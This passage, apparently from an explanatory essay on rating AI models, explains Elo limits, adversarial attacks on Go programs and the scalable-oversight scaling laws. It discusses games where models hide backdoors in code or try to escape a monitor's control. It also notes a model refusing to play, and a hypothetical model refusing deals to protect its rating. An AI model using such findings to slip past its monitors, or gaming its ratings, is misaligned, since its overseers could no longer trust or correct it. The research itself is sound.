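The poker ratings span a narrow range mainly because all but one of the 28 models are within 252 points of each other. Either the models are about equally good or 100 hands are too few for the better one to win reliably. Luck matters less in a longer match, so with 1,000 hands per match, a small rating lead would roughly triple without either model getting better at poker. Poker and chess ratings therefore measure skill in different units, and the size of the poker unit depends on how many hands the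 organisers count as one game.

Bargaining has the smallest spread. Two models divide a set of books, hats and basketballs, and each has its own private values for them. Both can gain from a deal, but the rating depends only on who did better, so a model that accepts the smaller share of a good deal loses. If they reach no agreement, both get nothing, which presumably counts as a draw. A model could therefore protect its rating by refusing deals that would benefit it. Many games also end in draws, including 12 of the 22 that Opus 5 played against Sol.

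The models' rankings also differ from game to game. Gemini 3.5 Flash is 6th in chess and last in poker, while Claude Opus 4.6 is 38th in chess and 12th in poker. The combined rating would also poorly predict the matches between Opus 5 and Sol. They are only 26 points apart on the combined list, but Opus 5 won 54 of their 68 games of checkers, Four in a Row, Dots and Boxes, and Lines of Action, and Sol won all eight of their chess games.

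The software update mentioned earlier, which affected eight models, also changed some ratings a great deal. Opus 4.6 rose from 46 to 147 on the combined list, while models whose software had not changed moved by at most 27 points over the same period.

Plomecka and colleagues supplement the single number with a profile of six scores for each model, covering abilities such as planning and language. Up to 15 researchers judged how much each game demands of each ability, and a model's score for an ability is an average that gives more weight to games that demand more of it. A very bad result in one game can go unnoticed in these six averages as easily as in a single one. Carbon, for example, is at the upper end of all six scales, even though it came last in Dots and Boxes, whose demands on planning, tactics and spatial reasoning the researchers each rated 4 out of 5.

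### Beating everyone and coming second

Elo ratings can put players in the wrong order even within a single transitive game, meaning one in which A usually beats C whenever A usually beats B and B usually beats C. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2023) show this in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*.

In their example, player 1 beats both of the others with probability g, and player 2 beats player 3 with probability d. Both probabilities are above one half, so player 1 is the best of the three in direct matches. When every pair plays equally often, however, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks players by their total scores. Player 1's total is 2g and player 2's is (1 − g) + d, so player 2 comes first whenever

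`3g < 1 + d`

Suppose g is 0.55 and d is 0.99, so 3g is 1.65 and 1 + d is 1.99. Player 1 scores 1.10 points out of 2, and player 2 scores 1.44. The fit ranks player 2 first, 89 rating points above player 1, who is 169 above player 3.

| Match | Actual score of the first-named player | Score implied by the ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 against player 2 | 55% | 37% |
| Player 1 against player 3 | 55% | 73% |
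| Player 2 against player 3 | 99% | 81% |

All three predictions are off by 18 percentage points, and the first has the wrong favourite. Whether the ranking is also wrong depends on its purpose. Player 2 would win more points than player 1 in a tournament against these opponents. But player 1 is the better choice for someone who only wants a better-than-even chance in a single match against either of the others.

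### How the schedule changes the ratings

If results are not additive, ratings also depend on who plays whom, as the earlier three-player example showed. With the probabilities above, which player ranks first depends on the schedule.

| Games played | Player 1's lead over player 2 | Player 1's lead over player 3 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs equally often | −89 | 169 |
| Only games involving player 1 | 35 | 35 |
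| Only games involving player 2 | 35 | 833 |
| Only games involving player 3 | −763 | 35 |

*Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity* (Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan, 2024) proves that this can happen whenever results are not additive. The proof uses schedules like the last three, in which only one chain of games connects any two players. Ratings can then match every result exactly, and the rating gap between two players is the sum of the gaps along the chain. If the results are not additive, some pair of players must have two possible chains with different sums, so a schedule containing one chain gives that pair a different rating gap from a schedule containing the other.

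They also prove that, for any fixed schedule that connects all the players, there is exactly one set of ratings at which the expected change from Elo's running update is zero. The ratings will therefore hover around definite values even if the game has many cycles, so stable ratings are not evidence that one number per player is enough.

Plomecka and colleagues removed each model in turn from Game Arena's combined list and simulated its return, drawing results from its ratings in the separate games. The top three models came back 61 to 71 points below their original ratings. The drop was due to scheduling rather than chance. The simulated scheduler gave badly matched pairs even fewer games than the real one had, usually two, so a larger share of the returning model's results came from close matchups, and its rating moved towards the middle of the list.

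### Cycles

The choices in rock–paper–scissors form a cycle, since each beats one of the other two and loses to the other. If one player always chose rock, another paper and a third scissors, their ratings would be equal. The Elo formula would then give each player a 50 per cent chance in every match, even though the same player in each pair would always win.

Most real games combine a ranking of players with some cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (Vadori and Savani, 2023) describes earlier work that compared such games to a spinning top, where height represents skill and the width at each height represents the number of cycles at that level. There are many cycles among middling players, few among weak ones and fewer still among the best.

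Vadori and Savani also analysed 20 versions of AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II. Seven of them formed a clear order at the top, one lost to all the others, and the 12 in between formed one large cycle. Their method gives those 12 the same rating. Ordinary Elo would usually give them different ratings, which a reader could easily mistake for differences in strength.

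### Giving each player more numbers

Multidimensional Elo, or m-Elo, which David Balduzzi and colleagues proposed in 2018, keeps the ordinary rating and adds one or more pairs of numbers, u and v, for each player. With one pair, and ratings in natural-log units, the model is

`log-odds of A over B = rating_A − rating_B + u_A × v_B − v_A × u_B`

The last two terms can represent a cycle such as rock–paper–scissors. If u and v are a player's coordinates on a map, the three players can stand at equal distances around a circle, so that each has an advantage over one neighbour and an equal disadvantage against the other. With a radius of 2.3, the favourite in each pairing would have a 99 per cent chance of winning.

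The disc rating of Bertrand and colleagues drops the ordinary rating and keeps only u and v. They prove that a single pair of numbers per player describes either a complete ranking or a game in which one cycle runs through all the players, apart from borderline cases. If it is a ranking, the formula can be rewritten as

`log-odds of A over B = consistency_A × consistency_B × (strength_A − strength_B)`

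Strength decides who is the favourite. Consistency determines how reliably a player beats weaker opponents and loses to stronger ones. If everyone has a consistency of 1, this is ordinary Elo. The following numbers reproduce the example in which Elo put player 2 first:

| | Strength | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 18.4 | 0.022 |
| Player 2 | 9.2 | 1 |
| Player 3 | 0 | 0.5 |

Player 1 is now the strongest, but has such low consistency that every match is nearly even. Matching the results proves little by itself, because two numbers per player can always reproduce the results of three players. Other sets of numbers would fit equally well, so the 9.2 gap in strength has no fixed meaning.

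A better test is to predict results that were not used in the fit. Bertrand and colleagues built artificial games by mixing the log-odds of a pure Elo game with those of a pure cycle, and left a fifth of the matchups out of the fit. The table gives the typical error in the predicted win probabilities for those matchups, in percentage points.

| Share of pure Elo in the mixture | Elo | Disc rating, one pair of numbers | Disc rating, two pairs of numbers |
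|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 75% | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| 50% | 19 | 18 | 5 |
| 25% | 25 | 11 | 2 |
| 0% | 28 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

One pair of numbers per player hardly improves on Elo in an even mixture of ranking and cycle, because it can describe either one but not both. Two pairs can describe both, but that takes four numbers per player. m-Elo with one extra pair did about as well as the one-pair disc rating on the mixtures, but it was off by 5 points on the pure Elo game, where it should have been exact. This is probably because Bertrand and colleagues fitted m-Elo to probabilities instead of log-odds, so their test may understate its accuracy.

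Vadori and Savani compared the methods on results between computer players in nine games, using three pairs of numbers for m-Elo and the disc rating. These are some of the percentages of matchups in which each method correctly identified the favourite. In Blotto, players divide troops between battlefields, and Go was played on a four-by-four board.

| Game | Elo | m-Elo | Disc rating |
|---|---|---|---|
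| Blotto | 77% | 94% | 95% |
| Small Go | 84% | 93% | 93% |
| AlphaStar | 86% | 92% | 92% |
| Connect Four | 86% | 94% | 94% |
| Small Hex | 93% | 96% | 97% |

Elo ratings gave the wrong favourite in 7 to 23 per cent of these matchups. Wrong favourites were common in small Go and Connect Four, even though people usually think of such games as having a clear order of strength. But machine-trained players may have odder weaknesses than human players, and methods with six or seven numbers per player will fit a table of results better than a method with one.

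The gain is smaller for human players. Bertrand and colleagues analysed 4.7 million games by strong players on Lichess. When they kept only pairs who had met more than 80 times, chess came out as fully transitive under the disc rating. StarCraft was less transitive, even among pairs with more than 200 games. For StarCraft, the extra numbers fitted noise until Bertrand and colleagues added a penalty that kept each player's consistency near 1, and the disc rating then improved modestly on Elo. This agrees with Tang and colleagues' finding that flexible methods need many games per player before they beat Elo.

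More numbers don't guarantee the right order either. Vadori and Savani constructed transitive games in which the ranking part of the disc rating, or of m-Elo, puts players in the wrong order. Their own remedy, hyperbolic Elo, shrinks large winning margins before fitting the ratings. If a player's margin is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing, the adjusted margin is

`tanh(β × margin) / β`

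In the three-player example, the margins are 0.10 for each of player 1's two narrow advantages and 0.98 for player 2's advantage over player 3. With β at 4, they become 0.095 and 0.250. Player 1's total is 0.190 and player 2's is 0.155, so player 1 comes first. Vadori and Savani prove that a large enough β gives the right order in any transitive game without ties, but a narrow advantage then counts almost as much as an overwhelming one.

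### A high rating with a known weakness

KataGo, an open-source Go program, is far stronger than any human in normal play. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes programs trained specifically to beat it. The most successful attack gets KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones and then captures it, because KataGo does not detect the threat in time. The attack worked even when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, although deeper search usually makes a Go program stronger.

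One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned to carry out the attack without a computer and convincingly beat several superhuman programs. Many professionals would presumably beat that researcher in a normal game, yet lose to KataGo if they didn't know the attack. That would be a cycle, which a single rating cannot represent.

KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from such attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), a follow-up to *Adversarial Policies*, studied these defences and found that the newer networks resisted the original attacker well but not attackers trained against them. One attacker won 47 per cent of its games against a network from May 2023. Another won 56 per cent against a network from May 2024 that had received more than twice as much defensive training and searched 65,536 positions per move. A human expert could still copy the attacks.

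Such a weakness barely affects a rating if few opponents know about it. Suppose a program scores 99 per cent against its usual opponents, which corresponds to a lead of 798 points. If one opponent in 1,000 uses an attack that wins 56 per cent of the time, that lead falls by about nine points, but an opponent who knows the attack and wants to win will use it in every game.

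## How skill at one task depends on general capability

A general rating would be most useful if it could predict how well a model will do at a task nobody has tested it on. That requires a rule linking general ratings to domain ratings, which measure skill at a single game or task. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) proposed such a rule and used it to estimate how often weaker AI systems could successfully supervise stronger ones. The paper took general ratings from Chatbot Arena and calculated domain ratings from games between language models.

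### The double ReLU curve

The proposed curve has the same flat, rising and flat parts as the line fitted to ratings in Hex, but its horizontal axis shows general rating instead of the logarithm of compute. If g is a model's general rating, then

`domain rating = floor + slope × [ReLU(g − g1) − ReLU(g − g2)]`

The ReLU (rectified linear unit) function leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Below g1, both terms are zero and the domain rating stays at its floor. Between g1 and g2, only the first term grows. Above g2, both terms grow at the same rate, so their difference stays constant and the domain rating stays at its ceiling.

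The curve has four parameters: the floor, the ceiling, and the two general ratings at which it bends. These also determine the slope:

`slope = (ceiling − floor) / (g2 − g1)`

Suppose a game has a floor of 800 and a ceiling of 1200, and the curve bends at general ratings of 1100 and 1300. Between those points, the slope is 2. Models with general ratings of 1000, 1150, 1250 and 1400 would have domain ratings of 800, 900, 1100 and 1200.

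The slope is the number of domain points a model gains for each general point. If one model leads another by 100 general points, its expected score in the game is 57 per cent with a slope of 0.5, 64 per cent with a slope of 1, and 76 per cent with a slope of 2. As in Hex, the straight line corresponds to a power law in strength, and here the exponent is the slope.

A slope depends on both rating scales as well as on the game. If careless voting halved every rating gap on the general list, every slope would double, even though no model's abilities had changed.

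### Choosing among four versions

If all the models in a study lie on the rising part of the curve, the data contain no information about its floor or ceiling. Engels and colleagues therefore fit four versions of the curve to each set of ratings: a straight line (two parameters), a line with a floor (three), a line with a ceiling (three), and the full curve (four).

The full curve can always fit at least as well as the line, because it includes the line as a special case. To decide whether the extra parameters are worthwhile, Engels and colleagues use the Akaike information criterion (AIC):

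`AIC = 2k − 2 ln L`

Here k is the number of parameters and L is the likelihood of the data under the best fit. The preferred version has the lowest AIC. An extra parameter adds 2 to the first term, so it lowers the AIC only if it raises ln L by more than 1, making the data more than about 2.7 times as probable.

With the study's 14 models, and assuming normally distributed errors around the curve, adding a floor or a ceiling lowers the AIC if it reduces the sum of squared errors by more than 13 per cent. Adding both requires a reduction of 25 per cent. These reductions are fairly easy to achieve with so few models, because a bend can be placed wherever it best fits one or two odd ones. A common correction for small samples raises the reduction required for adding both to more than 40 per cent.

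AIC also only ranks the candidates it is given, and all four are made of straight pieces. If it selects the plain line, the game may still have a ceiling above the strongest model in the study.

### Counting to 21

Engels and colleagues first tested the curve on a simple game where they expected to see all three parts. Two players take turns counting up from 1, each saying one to four numbers per turn. Whoever says "21" wins.

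Working backwards from 21 gives the winning strategy. A player who stops at 16 will win, because the opponent must stop somewhere from 17 to 20, and the player can then reach 21. By the same reasoning, 11, 6 and 1 are also good places to stop. Each of these four stopping points leaves a multiple of five numbers to be said. The first player can therefore always win by saying only "1" and then answering one number with four numbers, two with three, three with two, and four with one.

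Each model read the rules and wrote a program to play the game, rather than choosing each move itself. The programs then played each other, so the results depend on programming skill as well as on finding the strategy. Each model received one rating as first player and another as second player.

Both sets of ratings showed the three expected phases. Ratings were flat among the weakest models because their programs often made illegal moves or broke other rules. Ratings then rose roughly linearly with general rating, and levelled off among the strongest models, whose programs reliably followed the winning strategy. The first player always wins at that level, so first-player ratings levelled off higher than second-player ratings.

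The existence of the upper plateau is more certain than its height. Engels and colleagues fit the ratings without a prior, so the rating of a program that wins every game as first player has no upper limit. The plateau's height may therefore depend on a few faulty programs or on where the fitting software stopped.

Some first-player ratings at the low end don't fit the curve. Engels and colleagues suggest this is because a model can earn a high Arena rating by writing answers that people like, without being more capable. Luck could also contribute, since even a naive program that always picks the same number would open with the winning move. The game is good evidence that the curve can occur, but weaker evidence that other tasks follow it, because Engels and colleagues chose a game with an easy perfect strategy.

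### Separate ratings for each role

The main experiments use four games in which one side oversees the other:

- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify and vote out one hidden opponent.
- In Debate, a judge reads three rounds of argument for two opposing answers and picks one.
- In Backdoor Code, the overseer decides whether a program contains a deliberately hidden fault.
- In Wargames, a monitor tries to keep control of an AI system in a simulated scenario, and a third model decides who succeeded.

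Each model receives two ratings per game, one as overseer and one as the side being overseen, because the two roles need different skills. The fitting procedure counts each model as two players, so 14 models become 28 players, and every match is between an overseer and an overseen player. Both sets of ratings share one scale, so the gap between a model's two ratings predicts how well it would oversee a copy of itself.

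| Game | Overseer's rating as general rating rises | Overseen side's rating as general rating rises |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Rises, with the steeper slope | Rises |
| Debate | Rises | Roughly flat |
| Backdoor Code | Nearly flat | Rises steeply |
| Wargames | Rises | Roughly flat |

If both sides gain the same number of general points, the overseer's lead changes by that number times the difference between the two slopes. If the overseer's slope is 0.6 and its opponent's is 0.2, a gain of 400 general points on both sides would turn an even contest into a 160-point lead for the overseer, which gives it an expected score of 72 per cent.

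A side can have the more favourable slope and still lose often. In Wargames the slopes favour the overseer, but the overseen side still won often. In Backdoor Code they favour the overseen side, yet even the strongest models in that role won barely more than 50 per cent of games against the weakest overseers.

The steep slope in Backdoor Code may not last. Engels and colleagues found that it came from stronger models producing valid entries more often, and that these entries were no harder to detect than valid entries from weaker models. Once nearly all entries are valid, this source of improvement will run out and the slope should flatten.

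Slopes can also change with the question set. The Debate results in the table come from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Two other sets gave similar patterns, though one was noisy. On a fourth set, BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions, ratings were mostly flat for both sides. Engels and colleagues used only 20 questions from each set, so some of these differences could be due to which questions they drew.

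Role-specific ratings are useful outside oversight too. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had ten newer models play 31,472 games of Werewolf, a relative of Mafia. Two of the eight players are werewolves, and the rest include a Seer, who secretly learns other players' roles, and a Doctor. A conventional rating mixes a model's skill with the luck of being assigned a role whose side usually wins, so they instead estimated each model's contribution in each role. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash helped their side in every role. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning did reasonably well overall but harmed their side when playing the Seer.

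### Chained oversight

If a target model is too strong for a trusted model to oversee directly, intermediate models might help. The trusted model first oversees a slightly stronger one. If that succeeds, the stronger model becomes trusted and oversees the next, and so on up to the target. Engels and colleagues call this "nested scalable oversight", and it succeeds only if every step does.

Two gaps describe the problem. The general gap is the target's general rating minus the starting overseer's. The domain gap is the target's rating as the overseen side minus the starting overseer's rating as overseer. Let m_G and m_H be the slopes for overseers and for the overseen side, and divide the general gap into n equal steps, numbered from 0. If the starting overseer's domain rating is 0, then at step j

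`overseer's rating = j × m_G × general gap / n`

`overseen side's rating = domain gap − m_H × general gap + (j + 1) × m_H × general gap / n`

The Elo formula turns each pair of ratings into a chance of success, and the product of these chances is the chance that the whole chain succeeds. When both slopes are 1, the overseen side has the same lead at every step:

`lead = domain gap − general gap + general gap / n`

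Take a general gap of 500 points and a domain gap of 300, one of the cases that Engels and colleagues plot:

| Steps | Overseen side's lead at each step | Success at each step | Success of the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 50 | 43% | 18% |
| 3 | −33 | 55% | 16% |
| 4 | −75 | 61% | 14% |

More steps make each step easier, but they also add chances to fail. In this example, an overseer has a 200-point advantage over a model of equal general capability, so even very small steps each succeed at most 76 per cent of the time. A long chain will therefore almost certainly fail somewhere.

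Chaining also does little to stop success from falling as the target gets stronger. If the general gap in the same game doubles from 500 points to 1,000, doubling the number of steps keeps each step equally hard. The best success rate is then the square of the earlier one, so it falls from 18.4 per cent to 3.4 per cent.

The best number of oversight steps depends on how well an overseer does against a model of equal general capability. Engels and colleagues show that when the overseer has an overwhelming advantage over its equals, the best number is about one step for every 174 points of general capability, or about nine steps for a gap of 1,500. When the slopes are 1 and the overseen model has the advantage between equals, one step is best, because every intermediate model would also be at a disadvantage.

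Unequal slopes make some steps much harder than others. In another of their plotted cases, the overseer's slope is 1, the overseen side's is 2, the general gap is 1,000 and the domain gap is 1,200. The best chain of equal steps has four steps. By the formulas above, the first succeeds 85 per cent of the time and the last only 7 per cent, so the whole chain succeeds in fewer than one case in 100. Shorter steps near the top would help. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that unequal steps could do better, so they describe their results as lower bounds.

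That bound holds only if chaining works as modeled. Each game tested a single step, and nobody checked whether a model that had passed one step was a reliable overseer in the next. Multiplying the success rates also assumes that the steps are independent. If the same blind spot affects every overseer, failures will tend to coincide, and the chain will succeed more often than the product implies, but if an overseer misses a small fault that then weakens the next overseer, the chain will do worse.

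### Predicted success at a gap of 400 points

Engels and colleagues combined the chaining formulas with the lines fitted to their four games. For a target 400 general points above the starting overseer, the conference abstract of *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* gives these success rates, using the best number of steps for each game:

| Game | Predicted success of oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
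| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Another version of the paper gives 51.4 per cent for Debate and 9.8 per cent for Wargames. Success rates fall further as the gap widens.

These are all extrapolations, because no two models in the experiments were 400 points apart. The general ratings of the 14 models run from 1103, for Llama 3.2 3B, to 1377, for a version of GPT-4o, a range of 274 points. The calculation also assumes that every line continues indefinitely in both directions, with no floor or ceiling.

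Some of the resulting figures look too low. A judge who flipped a coin would be right half the time, so Debate's 51.7 per cent is barely better than guessing. Mafia's predicted 13.5 per cent is far below the 38 or 47 per cent of games that villagers would win if they all voted at random, depending on whether the first vote comes before or after the first night-time elimination. A very strong opponent might mislead villagers into doing worse than chance, but an overseer that knew it was outmatched could always vote at random. The line for overseers in Mafia should therefore have a floor at the win rate for random voting, and leaving it out makes oversight at large gaps look harder than it has to be.

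A ceiling on a skill rating can raise or lower the chance that oversight succeeds. In the worked example with a 500-point general gap, if the overseen side's rating levels off 100 points below the target's assumed rating, the best success rate rises from 18 to 24 per cent. If instead the overseer's rating levels off 100 points above where it starts, a two-step chain succeeds only 10 per cent of the time, and direct oversight, at 15 per cent, becomes the better choice. Neither ceiling is necessarily visible among the models used to fit the lines.

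### How well the data support the curve

It is hard to locate two bends with only fourteen models, half of which have general ratings between 1176 and 1255. A smooth S-curve would fit such data about as well as the double ReLU curve. If the two curves have the same floor, ceiling and steepest slope, they differ by at most 2 per cent of the total rise in the middle half of the sloping section, and by at most 12 per cent at the bends. For a game in which ratings rise by 300 points, that is 6 and 36 points.

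Differences of that size are hard to measure. In Wargames, each pair of models played 50 times. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused to play, so 13 models remained, and each played 650 games in each role. If the matches were close, the standard error of a rating would be about 14 points. That is small enough to detect a 36-point difference if several models are near a corner, but not a 6-point difference in the middle.

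The choice of curve matters much more outside the range of the data than within it. A straight line fitted to the middle of an S-curve will seem accurate until the curve bends, and then its error will keep growing.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) compared several curve shapes for the best benchmark scores that models reach at each level of training compute. An S-curve in the logarithm of compute fitted about as well as a more flexible curve and gave the best-calibrated predictions for data outside the fitted range. On four benchmarks, it still held for the next generation of open-weight models, with a coverage error within 2 per cent.

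An S-curve in benchmark scores can be consistent with a straight line in ratings, because scores are percentages and ratings are log-odds. A logistic curve, the usual kind of S-curve, becomes exactly straight in log-odds if it runs from 0 to 100 per cent. It conflicts with a straight line in ratings only if it levels off somewhere else, for example at the score that guessing would earn.

Errors in the general ratings, which are plotted on the horizontal axis, make the fitted lines too flat. The 14 general ratings have a standard deviation of about 80 points. If Arena's ratings were typically off from the models' real capability by 40 points, the fitted slopes would be about a quarter too small. This could partly explain the nearly flat lines in Debate and Wargames, but it would not make a steep line flat.

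The general scale may also flatten at the top, for the reasons given in the section on human votes, and this would have the opposite effect. If skill in a game rose in step with real capability while Arena increasingly failed to separate the best models, the points would bunch together horizontally but keep rising, so the line would seem to get steeper. If the game had also reached its ceiling, the strongest models would cluster in one spot and no plateau would be visible.

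Recent chess ratings from Plomecka and colleagues show that a general rating can reveal little about differences in chess skill among the leading models. Gemini 4 Carbon leads Gemini 4 Argon by 276 points in chess, but by only 7 on Arena's November 2026 list. Claude Fable 5.2 leads Claude Opus 4.6 by more than 900 points in chess, though the two are effectively tied on Arena. No single curve relating Arena ratings to chess ratings could pass close to all four models.

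Another limitation of the oversight games is that Engels and colleagues only prompted the models to play their roles and did not train them for those roles. Most models probably played both roles less well than they could have after training. If training helped one side more than the other, both the slopes and the starting advantage would change. Refusing to play also affects a model's rating, as it did for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

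### Tests with other models and games

No published study appears to have repeated the full exercise with newer models, but several have tested parts of it. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) estimated each model's general ability and its ability in each test subject. Most subject abilities closely followed the general one, but a smaller set differed from it substantially. A general rating should therefore be a reasonable first guess of a model's ability in most academic subjects.

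General capability seems to be a poorer guide to skill at games. *SocialGym* (2026) rated ten models on different kinds of social game. In games where both players choose a move from a table of payoffs, the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 came second and the 12-billion-parameter version came last, 166 points behind. In negotiation, nine of the ten models were within 27 points of one another.

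The ratings were also more spread out for longer games. Their standard deviation was 26 points for single-round games, 53 for games with a fixed number of rounds, and 89 for open-ended games. Since the same ten models played all three kinds, a line relating these ratings to general capability would tend to be steeper for longer games. This could be because longer games give a better player more opportunities to use its advantage, as longer poker matches do.

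Costa and Vicente (2025) found an even larger reversal in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*. They reduced Mafia to one decisive conversation between a mafioso, a detective who knows the mafioso's identity, and a villager who must decide which of them to believe. As the villager, Grok 3 Mini chose correctly 85.7 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 was correct 50.6 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing, and ranked below Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller and older model.

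Costa and Vicente also use a different formula for the result:

`log-odds that the mafioso wins = v × (m − d)`

Here m is the mafioso's skill at deceiving, d is the detective's skill at disclosing the truth, and v is the villager's sensitivity to the difference. If the two speakers are equally skilled, or the villager has no sensitivity, the formula gives each side an even chance. If the log-odds use natural logarithms and d is one unit above m, the mafioso wins 27 per cent of games when v is 1 and 12 per cent when v is 2. But a more sensitive villager does worse when the mafioso is the better speaker. If m is one unit above d, raising v from 1 to 2 increases the mafioso's chances from 73 to 88 per cent. Ordinary Elo ratings cannot represent this, because a higher rating for the overseer always improves the overseer's chances.

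The formula predicted results well in combinations of models left out of the fit. Its typical error was 8.5 percentage points, compared with 17.7 for always predicting 50 per cent. The models in each combination played 100 games, so chance alone would account for an error of about 5 points. But a constant prediction is easy to beat, and comparing the formula with the simple difference of two ratings would have better tested whether the multiplication is needed.

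For Debate, the newer evidence suggests that skill at the specific task matters more than general capability. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a weaker model judge whether a stronger model's answer was correct. They compared the judge's score when only the stronger model defended its answer with its score when a critic, another copy of the stronger model, also spoke. The last column shows how much the critic improved this score, which gives equal weight to correct and incorrect answers.

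| Stronger model and judge | Problems the stronger model solves alone | Problems the judge solves alone | Improvement in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 |

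The first two pairs worked on logic puzzles and the others on programming problems. The gap in problem-solving ability is almost the same within each of the last two pairs, but the critic helped one judge a great deal and made no clear difference to the other. With simpler instructions, the improvement for the last pair was still clear, at 7.3 points.

Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Neither the judge's problem-solving ability nor the gap between the critic's problem-solving and answer-checking abilities predicted which critic-judge pairs would benefit. They treat their explanation as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairs. The explanation supports measuring domain skill separately for each role, and suggests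 that a general rating is a poor substitute.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 for both debaters and asked various judges to choose between two statements about science and technology. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85 to 90 per cent after it read the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 per cent, though the fall could be due to chance. This is consistent with judging skill rising with general capability, since GPT-5.2 is the newer model, but two judges are too few to establish a trend.

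Human judges improved from 41 to 58 per cent. They started below 50 per cent partly because the experiment was designed so that about half of them held a mistaken belief about the topic. People have no Arena rating, so the fitted lines cannot predict how well a person would oversee a given model. Such a prediction would first require placing people on the general scale, or measuring their oversight skill directly in games against the models.

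## Ratings from test questions instead of opponents

A model can also get a rating by answering questions. Each question counts as an opponent, which the model beats by answering correctly, as in the Codeforces ratings described earlier. This method, called item response theory, comes from educational testing, where students who sat different exams still need comparable marks.

### A question as an opponent

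The chance of a correct answer follows an S-curve in the gap between the model's ability and the question's difficulty:

`chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))`

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50 per cent chance of answering it correctly. If every question has the same slope, this is the Rasch model mentioned earlier. If each question has its own slope, the slope shows how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model one unit above a question's difficulty answers correctly 88 per cent of the time if the slope is 2, but only 62 per cent if it is 0.5. A badly worded question might have a shallow slope, because even able models sometimes misread it.

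The slope also affects how much information an answer gives about ability. If p is the chance of a correct answer, this information is the square of the slope times p(1 − p), by the same reasoning as for games. Its total over all possible abilities equals the slope, however hard the question is. Making a question harder therefore moves its information up the scale without adding any. A test designer can choose many questions of similar difficulty to measure a narrow range of abilities precisely, or vary the difficulty to measure a wide range roughly.

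On a test of 200 equally hard questions with a slope of 1, the standard error of a model's estimated ability, converted to Elo points, is 25 points if the model gets half the questions right, 41 at 90 per cent and 123 at 99 per cent. If every model gets every question right, the test only shows that their abilities are all well above its difficulty.

A test that every model fails is just as uninformative, and multiple choice makes low scores harder to interpret. With four options, guessing gives an average score of 25 per cent. On a 200-question test, a score of 30 per cent is less than two standard errors above that.

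### How overlapping tests extend the scale

An easy test and a hard test can share one scale if some model has taken both. Suppose that all slopes are 1 and three models have these scores:

| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | |
| Model B | 90% | 20% |
| Model C | | 50% |

Model B is 2.20 units above the easy test's difficulty and 1.39 units below the hard test's, so the hard test is 3.58 units harder than the easy one. Model A is 0.41 units above the easy test, and model C is level with the hard one, so C is 3.18 units above A. Model A has never taken the hard test, but it should score about 4 per cent on it.

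The link between the two tests depends entirely on B. If B had scored 95 per cent on the easy test instead of 90, C's lead over A would grow to 3.93 units, even with A's and C's scores unchanged. Such links are most reliable when many models have taken both tests and scored well away from 0 and 100 per cent.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) joined 38 benchmarks in this way. It used 1,324 scores from 179 models, each with results on at least four benchmarks. A full table would have held 6,802 scores, so about four fifths were missing. Some scores came from the research group Epoch AI's own tests, and others from outside sources that did not all test models in the same way.

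Their equation treats a whole benchmark as if it were one question:

`score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − benchmark difficulty)))`

The curve is a smooth version of the double ReLU curve and runs from 0 to 100 per cent. Its slope mainly reflects how much the questions within a benchmark vary in difficulty. Ho and colleagues used average scores because results for individual questions were often unavailable. One drawback is that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight in the fit, even though the questions and answers would be the same.

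The fit starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. It then adjusts them all to minimise the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, plus a small penalty on large values.

The scale needs two fixed values, because adding a constant to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all and halving every slope. Elo ratings can also be shifted by a constant, but they can't be stretched, because a 400-point gap is defined as odds of 10 to 1. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common sense, to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, GPT-4 scored 1.60, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.81 and GPT-5 2.65.

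Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *Overview* counts 41 benchmarks. Its *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. The last row of the table below converts the slopes to Elo points.

| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
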